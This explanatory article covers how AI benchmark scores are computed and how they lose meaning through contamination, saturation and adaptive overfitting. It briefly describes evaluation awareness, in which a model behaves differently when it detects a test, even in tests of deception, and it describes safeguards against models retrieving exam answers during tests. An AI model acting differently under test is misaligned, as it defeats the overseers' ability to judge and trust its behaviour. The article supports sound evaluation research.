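# Benchmark obsolescence and overfitting in the evaluation of AI systems

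## What does a benchmark score tell us, and how can it stop doing so?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare systems. Benchmarking took hold in the late 1980s. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, had funded much of the early work in AI, had seen the field's grand promises fail, and had no good way to judge whether anything was improving. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) describes how DARPA responded by setting concrete problems, publishing data for building systems to solve them, and testing those systems on data the builders had not seen.

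Benchmarks now exist for many tasks, including handwriting recognition, weather forecasting, mathematics and programming. SWE-bench, for example, consists of faults to repair in real software. Developers cite benchmark scores as evidence of progress and consult them when deciding whether to release a model. Buyers use them too. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes benchmarks as a common measuring instrument that is useful to organisations short of time or expertise but cannot serve every purpose.

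### One item, from question to score

GSM8K is a benchmark of grade-school math word problems. A problem in its style might read: "A bakery fills seven boxes with twelve rolls each and has five rolls left over. How many rolls did it bake?" Problems like this make up the test set, which is used to score a system and which developers should keep out of its training data.

During the test, software called the harness sends the question to the model with some instructions, such as to end with a single number. The harness also includes the model's tools, limits and environment. It hardly matters for a word problem, but it matters a great deal when the model has to work in many steps, searching files and running programs. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, points out that such a test measures the model and its harness together.

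The model writes out its working and ends with 89. A grader, which can be a program, a model or a person, then decides whether the answer is correct. Here the grader is a short program that compares the final number with an answer key and records 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Programs are cheap and consistent, but this one might reject "eighty-nine". A grading model can handle free-form answers, but its verdicts vary between runs, and someone has to check a sample of them against human judgement. Experts are slow and expensive. Any grader is also limited by what the item's writers foresaw. For example, Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed an item about booking a flight because it found a loophole in the policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected answer.

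After n items, the scoring rule takes the average of the marks:

s = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

A model with 400 correct answers out of 500 scores 80%.

### How much a two-point lead proves

The 80% score is exact for these 500 questions and these particular answers. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* calls performance on the fixed set of questions "benchmark accuracy" and performance across the wider universe of similar questions "generalized accuracy." Most readers want to know the generalized accuracy, which 500 questions can only estimate.

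The usual way to put an error on that estimate is to treat the items as a random draw from the wider pool. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error, roughly the typical distance between the score and the true average, for items worth 0 or 1:

SE = √( s(1 − s) / n )

With s = 0.80 and n = 500, the standard error is √(0.16 / 500) ≈ 0.018, or about 1.8 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, from 76.5% to 83.5%. About 95 in 100 intervals built this way contain the true average.

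Suppose model A has this score of 80% and model B gets 410 answers right on the same benchmark, or 82%. B's standard error is about 1.7 points. The standard error of the difference is √(1.8² + 1.7²) ≈ 2.5 points, so the 95% interval for B's lead runs from about −2.9 to +6.9 points. Two equally good models could easily differ this much by chance, and B may even be the weaker one. For the 95% interval around a two-point lead to exclude zero at these scores, each model would have to answer roughly 3,000 items.

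That calculation ignores the fact that A and B answered the same questions, some of which are hard for both. A paired comparison accounts for this by using the difference between the models on each question. Suppose the models disagree on 70 questions, and B alone is right on 40 of them and A alone on 30. The standard error of the lead falls to about 1.7 points, and the interval (−1.3 to +5.3) still includes zero. If they disagree on only ten questions and B is right on all ten, the lead is still two points, but the standard error is 0.6 and the interval runs from 0.8 to 3.2. A reader who sees only the two headline scores cannot tell which case applies. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) recommends pairing as a general practice because it adds precision without requiring more questions.

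Part of the error in a score arises because a model often answers the same question differently on a second attempt. Averaging over several attempts at each item reduces this part, but Miller shows that it does not reduce the part that comes from the choice of items. Items may also be related, such as ten questions about one passage of text. Ten related questions usually provide less information than ten unrelated ones, so the simple formula makes the score look more precise than it is.

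### From 500 items to a decision

Someone who takes a score of 80% on GSM8K as a reason to let a model tutor children makes three inferences: from these items to similar items, from similar items to mathematical ability, and from that ability to performance as a tutor. The standard error bears only on the first. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Validity* stresses that larger item pools and narrower confidence intervals do not support the other two. Freiesleben and Zezulka similarly argue that a measurement supports a conclusion only together with further assumptions, and that bolder conclusions generally need more of them.

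Using a score to predict how a model would do on similar items assumes that the model is independent of the test set, that the items are independent draws from one population, and that there are enough of them. Contamination, the presence of test items, their answers or close equivalents in a model's training data, breaks the first assumption. A model trained on the bakery problem may recall 89 without multiplying anything, and its score then overstates how it would do on a new problem. Deleting exact copies from the training data only partly solves this, because it leaves semantic duplicates, which are training examples that pose the same problem as a test item in different words. A search for matching text would miss the bakery problem if it were rephrased or translated into French.

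A test set can stop being independent of a model even if none of its items leak. Developers test many versions of the model on it and keep the one that scores best. That version is probably good, but it also happens to suit these 500 items. Adaptive overfitting is the gap between test score and true performance that arises when earlier results on a test set guide later design choices.

The Stanford AIMS Lab treats contamination as a failure of the inference from a score to an ability, because memory is then causing the score. That is fair, but the problem usually shows up earlier, when someone tests the model on 500 new problems of the same kind.

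If a GSM8K score does carry over to new word problems, whether it also supports a claim about mathematical reasoning depends on construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability or tendency that its makers say it measures. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) separate the phenomenon of interest from the task and metric used to measure it. For GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is answering school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the answer key. People tend to measure the task and then talk about the phenomenon. This is understandable because users do not care about any particular mathematics benchmark, as Kearns (2025) observes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*. They care whether the system can do mathematics, because they want it to file taxes or teach.

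A test may be too narrow to support the claim made about it. A "reasoning" benchmark made entirely of arithmetic problems leaves out causal and spatial reasoning. Exams that forbid calculators use small numbers that are easy to work with by hand, and Bean and colleagues warn that scores on such questions would not predict performance on larger numbers. Scores may also reflect factors unrelated to the ability being tested. A model that favours option A in multiple-choice questions scores higher if A is often the right answer, and a model that solves a problem but ignores the formatting instructions scores lower. These effects are systematic, so adding more items does not average them out.

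Developers can further weaken construct validity through benchmark-targeted training, which means training on material that resembles a benchmark but doesn't include its test items. For example, a developer might train a model on a million generated word problems in the style of GSM8K. The model could do just as well on new problems in that style, so its score would still indicate how well it does on similar problems, but its performance on other kinds of mathematics might improve much less than its score. This is a problem if the score is used as evidence of broader mathematical ability, but not if the claim is only that the model can solve school word problems.

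**Performance in use.** A real ability may be less useful in practice than the test suggested. The AIMS Lab chapter gives the example of a model that scores 95% on textbook medical questions and then faces questions in a clinic, which are messier and may rest on ambiguous information. The scoring rule can also fail to reflect what matters in use. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that common accuracy measures for weather forecasts often penalise errors on rare storms too lightly, although a warning service exists largely because of those storms. Usefulness also depends on consistency. An agent that succeeds in 75% of its attempts will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time (0.75³), if the attempts are independent.

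Transfer is how well a benchmark result predicts results on other tests or in real use. Transfer to other tests is evidence about the ability, and transfer to real use is evidence about the last step of the chain.

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, correct or not, that someone is testing it. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from a network of nine countries and the European Union, warns that a model's behaviour may shift when the input contains cues of a test that are unlikely to appear in real use. The problem seems worst for tests of tendencies, such as whether a model would deceive a user, because good behaviour during the test is the only evidence. The shift can occur even if the model does not mention the test in its written reasoning, so a transcript without such remarks does not rule it out.

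### Sound scores that no longer help

A benchmark can satisfy every condition described so far and still stop being useful if it becomes saturated, meaning that the best models score so near its ceiling that nobody can tell them apart. Researchers tested new methods for some years on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, but accuracy has since reached about 99.87% and they now regard it as essentially solved. On a 500-item test, a model that scores 99% misses only five items, so even a far better model can gain at most five, and fewer if the answer key is wrong on some of them. A score of 99% is still good evidence that a model can do the task, but it doesn't help anyone choose between two models that both have it.

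In stagnation, too, the benchmark cannot distinguish the best models, but their scores are far from the ceiling. For example, five models might score between 40% and 42% on 500 items, where the standard error of each score is about 2.2 points.

A score can also stay accurate while the decision comes to depend on something the benchmark doesn't measure. Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could help cause serious harm, for example in cyberattacks or biology. Suppose a company's new model does poorly on a well-made biology test, which is reassuring. If the same model can break into computer networks on its own, the biology score is still correct but gives no grounds for thinking the model safe to release. NAAIMES advises evaluators to decide why they are testing before they choose a benchmark. They have to reconsider that purpose when a new risk appears.

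### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart proposed Goodhart's law in 1975, after central banks had adopted monetary measures as targets and the link between those measures and inflation had broken down. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) cites Marilyn Strathern's popular 1997 version of the law, which is that a measure stops being a good one once people treat it as a target.

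Goodhart's law describes the failures that come from aiming at the score, including adaptive overfitting, benchmark-targeted training, and contamination when a developer lets test items into the training data to raise the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) lists imperfect correlation between a proxy and the goal among the mechanisms behind the law. Because of this imperfect correlation, a developer who keeps the top-scoring version of a model selects partly for luck. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) explains how a measure can lose validity in this way. Researchers check the measure on the models that exist at the time. Later models come from developers who set out to do well on it, and the old relation between score and quality may not hold for those models.

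A benchmark score can be uninformative for reasons that Goodhart's law doesn't cover. Careless web scraping can accidentally put test questions in the training data, the test may have measured the wrong thing from the start, or models may saturate it simply by becoming better at the task. A new risk can also make a score irrelevant, even if no developer ever tried to raise it.

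## How soon do benchmarks stop separating the best models?

Scores on a popular benchmark often climb quickly after its release and then level off. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues described this pattern in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022) and found that saturation was already common, but they had no numerical criterion for it and did not analyse its causes. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues proposed a criterion and used it to classify 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks as highly saturated. That count depends a good deal on one choice in their formula. Dated scores on individual benchmarks show more directly how long a benchmark stays useful.

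### Three score histories

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) is a set of multiple-choice science questions that require expert reasoning even with a search engine. Its "diamond" subset has 198 questions that expert checkers answered correctly but at most one of three non-experts did. Guessing among the four options scores about 25%. When GPQA came out in November 2023, the best model in its paper, GPT-4, scored 38.8%.

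*GPQA Diamond* (2026), a leaderboard from the model-testing company Vals AI, lists later scores. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o scored 50.3%, Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) 91.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (February 2026) 95.5%. On 1 September 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was still first, and the fifth-placed model had 93.9%. The gap between them, about three questions or 1.5 points, is smaller than the standard error of about 2.3 points. The leader had missed only nine questions. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models.

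GPQA separated the best models for a little over two years. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) credited it with "remarkable staying power" but considered it clearly saturated by May 2026.

By then the test conditions could matter more than the choice among the leading models. According to the blog baoilleach (2026), GPT-5.2 scored 88% at medium effort and 91% at its highest effort setting, a difference twice the gap between Vals AI's first and fifth models. Refusals can have a much bigger effect. Anthropic's safeguards stop Claude Fable 5 from answering some science questions, and a fallback option passes those questions to Claude Opus 4.8. Fable 5 scores 93.2% on GPQA Diamond with the fallback, but 55.6% if refusals count as failures, as DeepLearning.AI reported in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*.

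Scores on Humanity's Last Exam started much lower. It has 2,500 questions at the frontier of human knowledge, and the best score in the paper that introduced it, by Phan and colleagues (2025), was 8%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 74.2% with tools in November 2026. Test conditions differ across these two scores and the ones in between.

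| Date | Model | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Best model in the exam's paper | 8% | No tools |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | No tools |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 64.7% | Web search, web pages and running code |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 53% | Independent test; the model refused 9% of the questions |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 74.2% | Tools |

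Tools added about eight points to Mythos Preview's score, so they probably explain only a small part of the 66-point rise since 2025. But they create a new risk that a model will find the answers on the web. According to hugobowne in *Humanity’s Last Exam*, Anthropic guarded against this in the April test by blocking sources known to discuss the exam, having Claude Opus 4.6 read every transcript for signs of retrieved answers, and marking confirmed cases as wrong.

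A top score of 74% leaves room for improvement, but at least one tester has already dropped the benchmark. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, used both GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam in its index of model intelligence. The November version, in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, has neither and includes HLE-Diamond, a refined 1,000-question version of Humanity's Last Exam.

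Scores rose faster still on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark from Epoch AI. Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% in early 2026 and Claude Fable 5 about 88% in June, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Both ran in Epoch AI's standard harness at maximum effort, but Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists an old and a new version of Tier 4, so the two scores may not refer to exactly the same problems. With GPT-5.5 at about 75%, the benchmark still separated the leaders in June, but it left little room for higher scores.

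### Why the useful period is short

A benchmark covers a limited range of difficulty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, turned this idea into a simple statistical model and fitted it to 1,324 scores, from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. Each AI model has a capability C, each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α, and the predicted score is

score = σ( α(C − D) ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

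The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. An AI model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. A small gain in capability changes the score a lot near 50%, but even a large gain hardly changes it near 0% or 100%. Ho and colleagues point out that GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, even though GPT-2 is much more capable.

They estimate that the best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year. For a score to go from 5% to 95%, α(C − D) has to rise by about 5.9, which takes 5.9 / (0.55α) years. If the slope α were 5, for example, the rise would take about two years, and if it were 10, about one year. The slope is steeper when the tasks are similar in difficulty. A benchmark with a wide range of difficulty should therefore last longer, but it will also show a smaller difference between two models of similar capability.

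The curve is an approximation, partly because a single number cannot describe everything a model is good at. Ho and colleagues found, for example, that Claude models did better than predicted on one coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Scores also may not span the full range from 0% to 100%, since guessing gets about 25% on four-option questions and errors in an answer key can keep even a perfect model below full marks.

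### A count of 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues looked for a way to tell when scores on a benchmark have levelled off. They started with the 190 benchmarks used in 61 reports by major developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba, published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept those that appeared in at least five reports and had public documentation, a clear scoring procedure, text-only tasks and a reasonably current leaderboard. They then added benchmarks from highly cited papers and searched for kinds that were still scarce, such as multilingual ones. The final 60 were between 1 and 114 months old.

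Distinguishing saturation from stagnation matters because stagnation can end. In their slides for the paper, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the example of ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract puzzles that began to separate models again after a breakthrough in how developers built the models.

To put a number on saturation, the researchers compare the first and fifth scores on a leaderboard, s₁ and s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, where SE = √( [s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / m )

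index = exp(−R²)

The index is 1 if the two scores are equal and falls towards 0 as the gap grows relative to its standard error. Values of 0.9 or more count as "very high" saturation, 0.7 to 0.9 as "high", 0.3 to 0.7 as "moderate", 0.01 to 0.3 as "low", and lower values as "very low". The standard error follows the usual formula but uses an "effective" number of items, m, equal to the square root of the actual number.

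Suppose the best model scores 90% on 500 items and the fifth scores 88%. The effective number of items is √500 ≈ 22.4, so the standard error is √(0.1956 / 22.4) ≈ 0.094, or 9.4 points. R is 2 / 9.4 ≈ 0.21 and the index is about 0.96, which is "very high". If the formula uses all 500 items instead, the same scores give a standard error of 2.0 points, an R of 1.01 and an index of about 0.36, which is "moderate".

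Akhtar and colleagues publish the working for five benchmarks. The last column below repeats it with the full number of items.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap, first to fifth (points) | Index in the study | Index with all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
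| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

In the study's own sensitivity analysis, the two versions rank the 60 benchmarks similarly, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 11 benchmarks (18.3%) keep their label. Comparing the first model with the third instead of the fifth also gives a correlation of 0.92, and 48.3% of the benchmarks keep their label. Akhtar and colleagues note that most of the changes are between neighbouring labels. However, MATH-500 drops from "very high" to "low".

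The researchers used the square root of the number of items rather than the full count because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and the full counts would give the largest ones tiny standard errors. But a very large test does measure more precisely if its items are independent, and treating 500 items as 22 is a severe correction. If the best model scores 90% on 500 items and the fifth-best scores 84%, the gap is 2.8 ordinary standard errors, and a conventional test would easily separate the two models. But the study's index for this case is about 0.70, on the border of "high" saturation.

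The full count has problems too. Luck alone will separate first place from fifth, because they are the extremes of a group. Five equally good models with independent errors would typically show a gap of about 1.6 standard errors, which would give a full-count index of around 0.07, or "low", even though the models were equally good. Real leaderboards also contain errors that do not shrink with more items, such as differences in harness between entries. Some allowance for these errors is reasonable, but the data give no particular reason to use the square root. The index is better for ranking benchmarks than for deciding whether any one of them has saturated.

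The index also does not measure whether scores are near the ceiling, which distinguishes saturation from stagnation. Akhtar and colleagues use the best observed score as a stand-in for the ceiling, so by that standard the best model is always at the ceiling. LiveBench has the highest index in the table even though its leaders score around 79%, which the researchers call stagnation. Their 29 "highly saturated" benchmarks therefore include both saturated and stagnant ones. Of these 29, 14 have an index of 0.9 or more. Using the full item counts would lower each index or leave it unchanged, so that number could not rise.

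### Age, private test sets and test size

Older benchmarks were saturated somewhat more often. Of the benchmarks less than 24 months old, 42.9% had a high index, compared with 54.5% of those over 60 months old. The trend is not statistically significant, which is unsurprising with so few benchmarks. If each age group had 20, the standard error of the difference would be about 16 points, more than the difference itself. Age may well matter, since it had one of the most consistent effects in a regression that controlled for several other properties, but the data are too limited to show how much.

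The researchers' choice of sample may have hidden part of an age effect. They needed current leaderboards, and testers tend to stop running a benchmark once it is no longer informative, as Vals AI did with GPQA. Old benchmarks that saturated and fell out of use would then be missing. The study also compares different benchmarks at one moment and does not follow the same ones over time, so it cannot give a typical number of months to saturation.

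Test size was the other consistent predictor, with larger benchmarks having lower indices. This is partly a result of the formula. If a benchmark has 16 times as many items and the scores stay the same, the study's standard error halves and R doubles. In the example with scores of 90% and 88%, the index falls from 0.96 to 0.83 without any change in the models. A longer test does distinguish models better, but the regression is not independent evidence of that, because the index is calculated partly from the number of items.

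The study found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but only four of the 60 were private, too few to distinguish no protection from a good deal of it. If keeping a test set private halved the rate of saturation, from 50% to 25%, two or more of four private benchmarks would still be saturated about a quarter of the time, and they would look no different from public ones. The evidence is therefore too weak to support the claim in Akhtar and Reuel's slides, which list private test sets under "myth busting", with "no protective effect".

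Another reason to expect private benchmarks to saturate eventually is that models will still score higher as they get better at the task, even if secrecy makes the questions harder to memorise. A private test set could therefore make scores more trustworthy without making the benchmark last longer.

Some of the other differences in the study reflect the benchmarks' ages. English-only benchmarks were saturated more often than multilingual ones, but they were also older, at 48.9 months on average against 32.9. Benchmarks with documented faults, such as wrong answers or contamination, were also saturated more often, and they were on average about 20 months older than the rest. Benchmarks with open-ended answers (31) showed no visible advantage over multiple-choice ones (28). Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated at similar ages, and BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning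 tasks, was still unsaturated after years of use. Expert authorship is probably the study's most useful lead for benchmark designers, although age differed between these groups as well.

The underlying data have some errors. The study's example table lists 564 items for GPQA Diamond, which has 198. Correcting the count raises the index for the scores in that table from about 0.80 to 0.88, which leaves GPQA in the same band.

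### When saturation means mastery

Akhtar and colleagues regard saturation as neutral in itself, because if a benchmark is valid and measures a clearly defined ability, top scores near the ceiling may simply mean that models have mastered the task, as they have with MNIST's handwritten digits.

Clustered scores alone don't show that models have mastered a benchmark. LiveBench's leaders were within about a point of each other but still missed a fifth of the marks. The case for mastery is better on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The best score in the 2021 paper on the original benchmark was GPT-2's 6.9%, whereas the top five models in the study score between 98.2% and 99.2%. However, Akhtar and colleagues also record contamination for MATH-500, so memorization may account for some of those marks. Similar results on newly written problems would make the case for mastery much stronger.

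An average close to the ceiling can also hide a weakness. If 25 of 500 mathematics questions are about probability, a model that fails every one of them can still score 95%. That score would show that the model can solve most problems of this kind, but not that it can be trusted with probability. Separate scores for each topic would reveal the problem if there were enough questions on each to measure it.

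A model can master a benchmark without getting a perfect score. Epoch AI's newsletter mentions a question from GSM8K, the benchmark of school word problems, that GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly gets wrong. It is a bit of a trick question, and people get it wrong too. The newsletter compares such slips to human cognitive biases and says they probably have limited practical relevance, since a model would be better at catching them in the course of a larger task. Failing this one question is weak evidence that a model can't do school arithmetic.

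GPQA supports a similarly limited claim. A score of 95% on 198 questions is good evidence that a model can answer difficult multiple-choice science questions, provided it did not learn the answers beforehand. The score does not measure whether the model can choose a problem worth studying or notice that an experiment has gone wrong.

A task that the best models have mastered may still be hard for others. Vals AI's GPQA results run from 27.0% to 95.5%, with Qwen 3.8 27B at 88.9% and Llama 4 Scout at 47.0%. That difference can help someone choose a cheap model, or one that runs on a local computer, even though the benchmark no longer helps to choose among the top five.

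## Can repeated use of a test mislead without any leak?

Developers learn a little about a test's answers from each score they see, and over the years they may run thousands of models on the same test set. The resulting adaptive overfitting can be severe in theory, but the large studies of it, which mostly covered image classifiers and other older kinds of model, have found very little. There is more reason to worry about a simpler problem, in which a developer tests many versions of a model and reports only the best score.

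### A million models chosen in advance

Suppose first that nobody learns anything from the scores. A group settles on k models before the test and then runs them all on n items. Luck pushes each score up or down a little, and with more models the largest of these errors will tend to be larger. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard bound. The probability that at least one of the k scores is more than ε away from that model's true accuracy is at most

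2k · exp(−2ε²n)

Setting this to 5% and solving for ε gives

ε = √( ln(40k) / 2n )

For one model and 10,000 items, ε is √(3.69 / 20,000) ≈ 0.014, or 1.4 points. For a million models, it is √(17.5 / 20,000) ≈ 0.030, or 3.0 points. The error only about doubles because k appears inside a logarithm.

### How to score 56% on coin flips

The bound no longer holds once a model depends on earlier scores. For example, a test might have 10,000 yes-or-no items with answers chosen by coin toss, so that no model can truly do better than 50%. An attacker submits 400 random answer sheets and sees each score.

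The standard error of each score is 0.5 points, and the scores differ from 50% by about 0.4 points on average. The attacker inverts every sheet that scored below 50%, changing each yes to no and each no to yes, so a score of 49.6% becomes 50.4%. The 400 sheets now average about 50.4%. For each item, the attacker then picks the answer that most of the sheets give.

On average, about 201.6 of the 400 votes on an item are correct, with a standard deviation of 10 votes. The correct answer wins the vote on about 56% of items, which is the combined sheet's score. On 10,000 new coin flips, the sheet would score 50%.

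While the gain is small, it is roughly √(k/n) / π, so using four times as many sheets would about double it. If the attacker had fixed 400 sheets in advance and never combined them, the bound above would limit the error to 2.2 points, about a third of the gain from the vote.

Blum and Hardt's version of the attack discards the sheets that score below half. It would reach about 54.5% here, but its gain grows at the same rate. They simulated it on Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning competitions, using 12,000 random labels. The combined sheet scored much better than chance on the 4,000 labels behind the public leaderboard but stayed near 50% on the other 8,000.

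Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) point out in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* that honest researchers do something a little like this when they combine several models that each did well on a test.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's defence, the Ladder mechanism, reveals less to participants. The organiser keeps the answers secret and chooses a step, such as one point. If a new submission beats the participant's previous best by more than the step, the leaderboard shows the new score, rounded to the nearest step. Otherwise it still shows the old score. For example, if a participant on 80% submits a model that scores 80.6%, the leaderboard still shows 80%, but if the model scores 82.3%, it shows 82%.

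The voting attack works only if the attacker can tell whether each sheet scored above or below 50%. With the Ladder, the attacker learns something new only when a sheet sets a clear record, and records soon become rare. Blum and Hardt estimate that the number of useful answers grows with the logarithm of k rather than with k. When they adapted the attack to the Ladder, the error in their simulation was still no larger than chance would produce among that many random sheets.

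A good step size is hard to choose in advance, so a second version of the Ladder instead uses the standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition through it, and only a few places in the top ten changed. The Ladder therefore did little harm, but the replay couldn't show much benefit because the competition had hardly any overfitting to prevent.

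Blum and Hardt's theorem also bounds the mechanism's error whatever the participants do, but the bound is loose. For 10,000 items and 400 submissions, it allows an error of about 16 points even at the best step size. The voting attack gains less than that even with no defence, so for a test of this size the simulation is better evidence than the theorem.

The Ladder has two practical limits. A participant with several accounts can collect more feedback, and *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of items needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts. The Ladder also works only if the organiser alone can score submissions. Public benchmarks normally make their answers available, so anyone can compute exact scores as often as they like.

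### Rebuilding two famous test sets

The direct way to look for adaptive overfitting is to write a new test and run the old models on it. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this for CIFAR-10, which has tiny images in ten categories, and ImageNet, which has photographs in a thousand. Researchers had used both benchmarks intensively for almost ten years. The team returned to the original image sources, followed the original labelling instructions, and collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

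| Benchmark | Model | Original test | New test | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Best model | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (an older method) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | Best model | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |
| ImageNet | VGG | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |

Every model did worse on the new test, by far more than luck could explain, but the pattern of losses doesn't look like the result of a decade of overfitting. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old images, the newest models should have lost the most, because their designers had the most earlier results to learn from. The newest models generally lost the least, and the order of the models hardly changed. In a straight-line fit, each extra point on the original test went with 1.69 extra points on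 the new one for CIFAR-10 and 1.11 for ImageNet.

Recht and colleagues think the new images were simply harder. To check how much the choice of images matters, they built three new ImageNet test sets from the same pool. The sets differed in how often paid workers had agreed that an image belonged to its category. On the set with the least agreement, average scores fell by 11.8 points. They fell by 3.2 on the middle set and rose by 2.1 on the set with the most agreement. The researchers had checked the labels in all three, so a seemingly minor choice in cleaning the data moved average scores by about 14 points.

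A slope above 1 is weaker evidence against overfitting than it may seem, because good models score close together near the top of an easy test and a harder test spreads their scores out. Recht and colleagues suggest allowing for this by converting each accuracy into standard deviations on a normal curve. On that scale, the drop is between 0.42 and 0.48 for all seven CIFAR-10 models in their summary table, both old and new. A uniformly harder test would therefore explain the whole pattern, with no sign that later models had overfitted more. On ImageNet, the drop runs from about 0.31 to 0.36 and is slightly larger for the newer models, which is consistent with perhaps a percentage point of extra overfitting.

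The comparison cannot detect overfitting that inflates every model's score on the old test by the same amount. Recht and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that ruling it out would probably require new items from exactly the same source as the old ones.

### One hundred and twenty competitions

Kaggle shuffles each competition's test set and splits it in two. Contestants see their scores on the public part during the competition, and the private part decides the winner at the end. If the split is random, neither part should be systematically harder, so consistently better public scores point to overfitting.

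Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared public and private scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each. The scores generally agreed closely, even in a competition with 35,247 submissions. Among the top 10% of submissions in the four largest competitions scored by accuracy, the scores differed by about a point in two competitions, and the public score was too high in only one of those.

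In most of the four, a stricter statistical check did find more large gaps than chance should produce, especially among the top submissions. So some overfitting probably occurs, but its effect is usually below one percentage point.

Five of the 34 accuracy competitions had noticeably larger gaps. In one, the split was not properly random. In three others, the public or private part had only 90 to 209 items, and the fifth used about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues set these aside as outliers and suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum. Excluding them is fair when asking whether people overfit to large tests, but theory predicts more overfitting on small ones.

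Kaggle contestants also have a reason to distrust the public score, because the private score decides who wins. A developer who advertises a benchmark result has less reason to be careful.

### Why the damage was so small

Blum and Hardt suggested that researchers may already behave a bit like the Ladder. If they only check whether a new model clearly beats the best earlier one, they get little information from the test.

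Mania and colleagues argue that similarity between models reduces the risk of overfitting to a reused test. They compared 66 ImageNet classifiers and found that two models were both right or both wrong on an image 85% of the time on average, against 62% if models with the same accuracies had made their mistakes independently. When models succeed on the same items, the chance selection of test items raises or lowers their scores in much the same way, so choosing the highest scorer exploits chance less. At these levels of agreement, chance differences in score between two equally good models are about a third smaller than they would be with independent mistakes.

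Tests with more possible answers are also harder to overfit through repeated use. A random guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no item but only once in a thousand on an ImageNet photograph. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019), in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse*, attacked ImageNet by starting from a good model and making it choose between its two most likely categories for each image. Their best attack gained about 3 points from 5,000 submissions on 50,000 images. The voting attack would gain about 10 points from the same number of submissions on 50,000 coin flips.

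Recht and colleagues add that researchers could test only models that standard training methods produced from a fixed training set, a far narrower range than all possible answer sheets. Their results do not show which explanation matters most, and Mania and colleagues expect that several work together.

### From image classifiers to language models

These studies are good evidence that ordinary tuning does not ruin a test with 10,000 or more items, but many language-model benchmarks are much smaller. For 100 models chosen in advance, the bound on the largest error is 2.0 points with 10,000 items and 14.5 points with the 198 items in GPQA Diamond. The largest error would usually be smaller than the bound, but chance affects scores much more on the smaller test, so a developer who picks the highest-scoring model is selecting more for luck.

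ImageNet researchers could change their model after a disappointing score, but they usually trained it on the same images. Language-model developers also choose their training data, so they can respond to a low score by training for the benchmark. This can raise scores much more than picking models that happened to score well, so the argument that a narrow range of models limits overfitting is weaker for language models.

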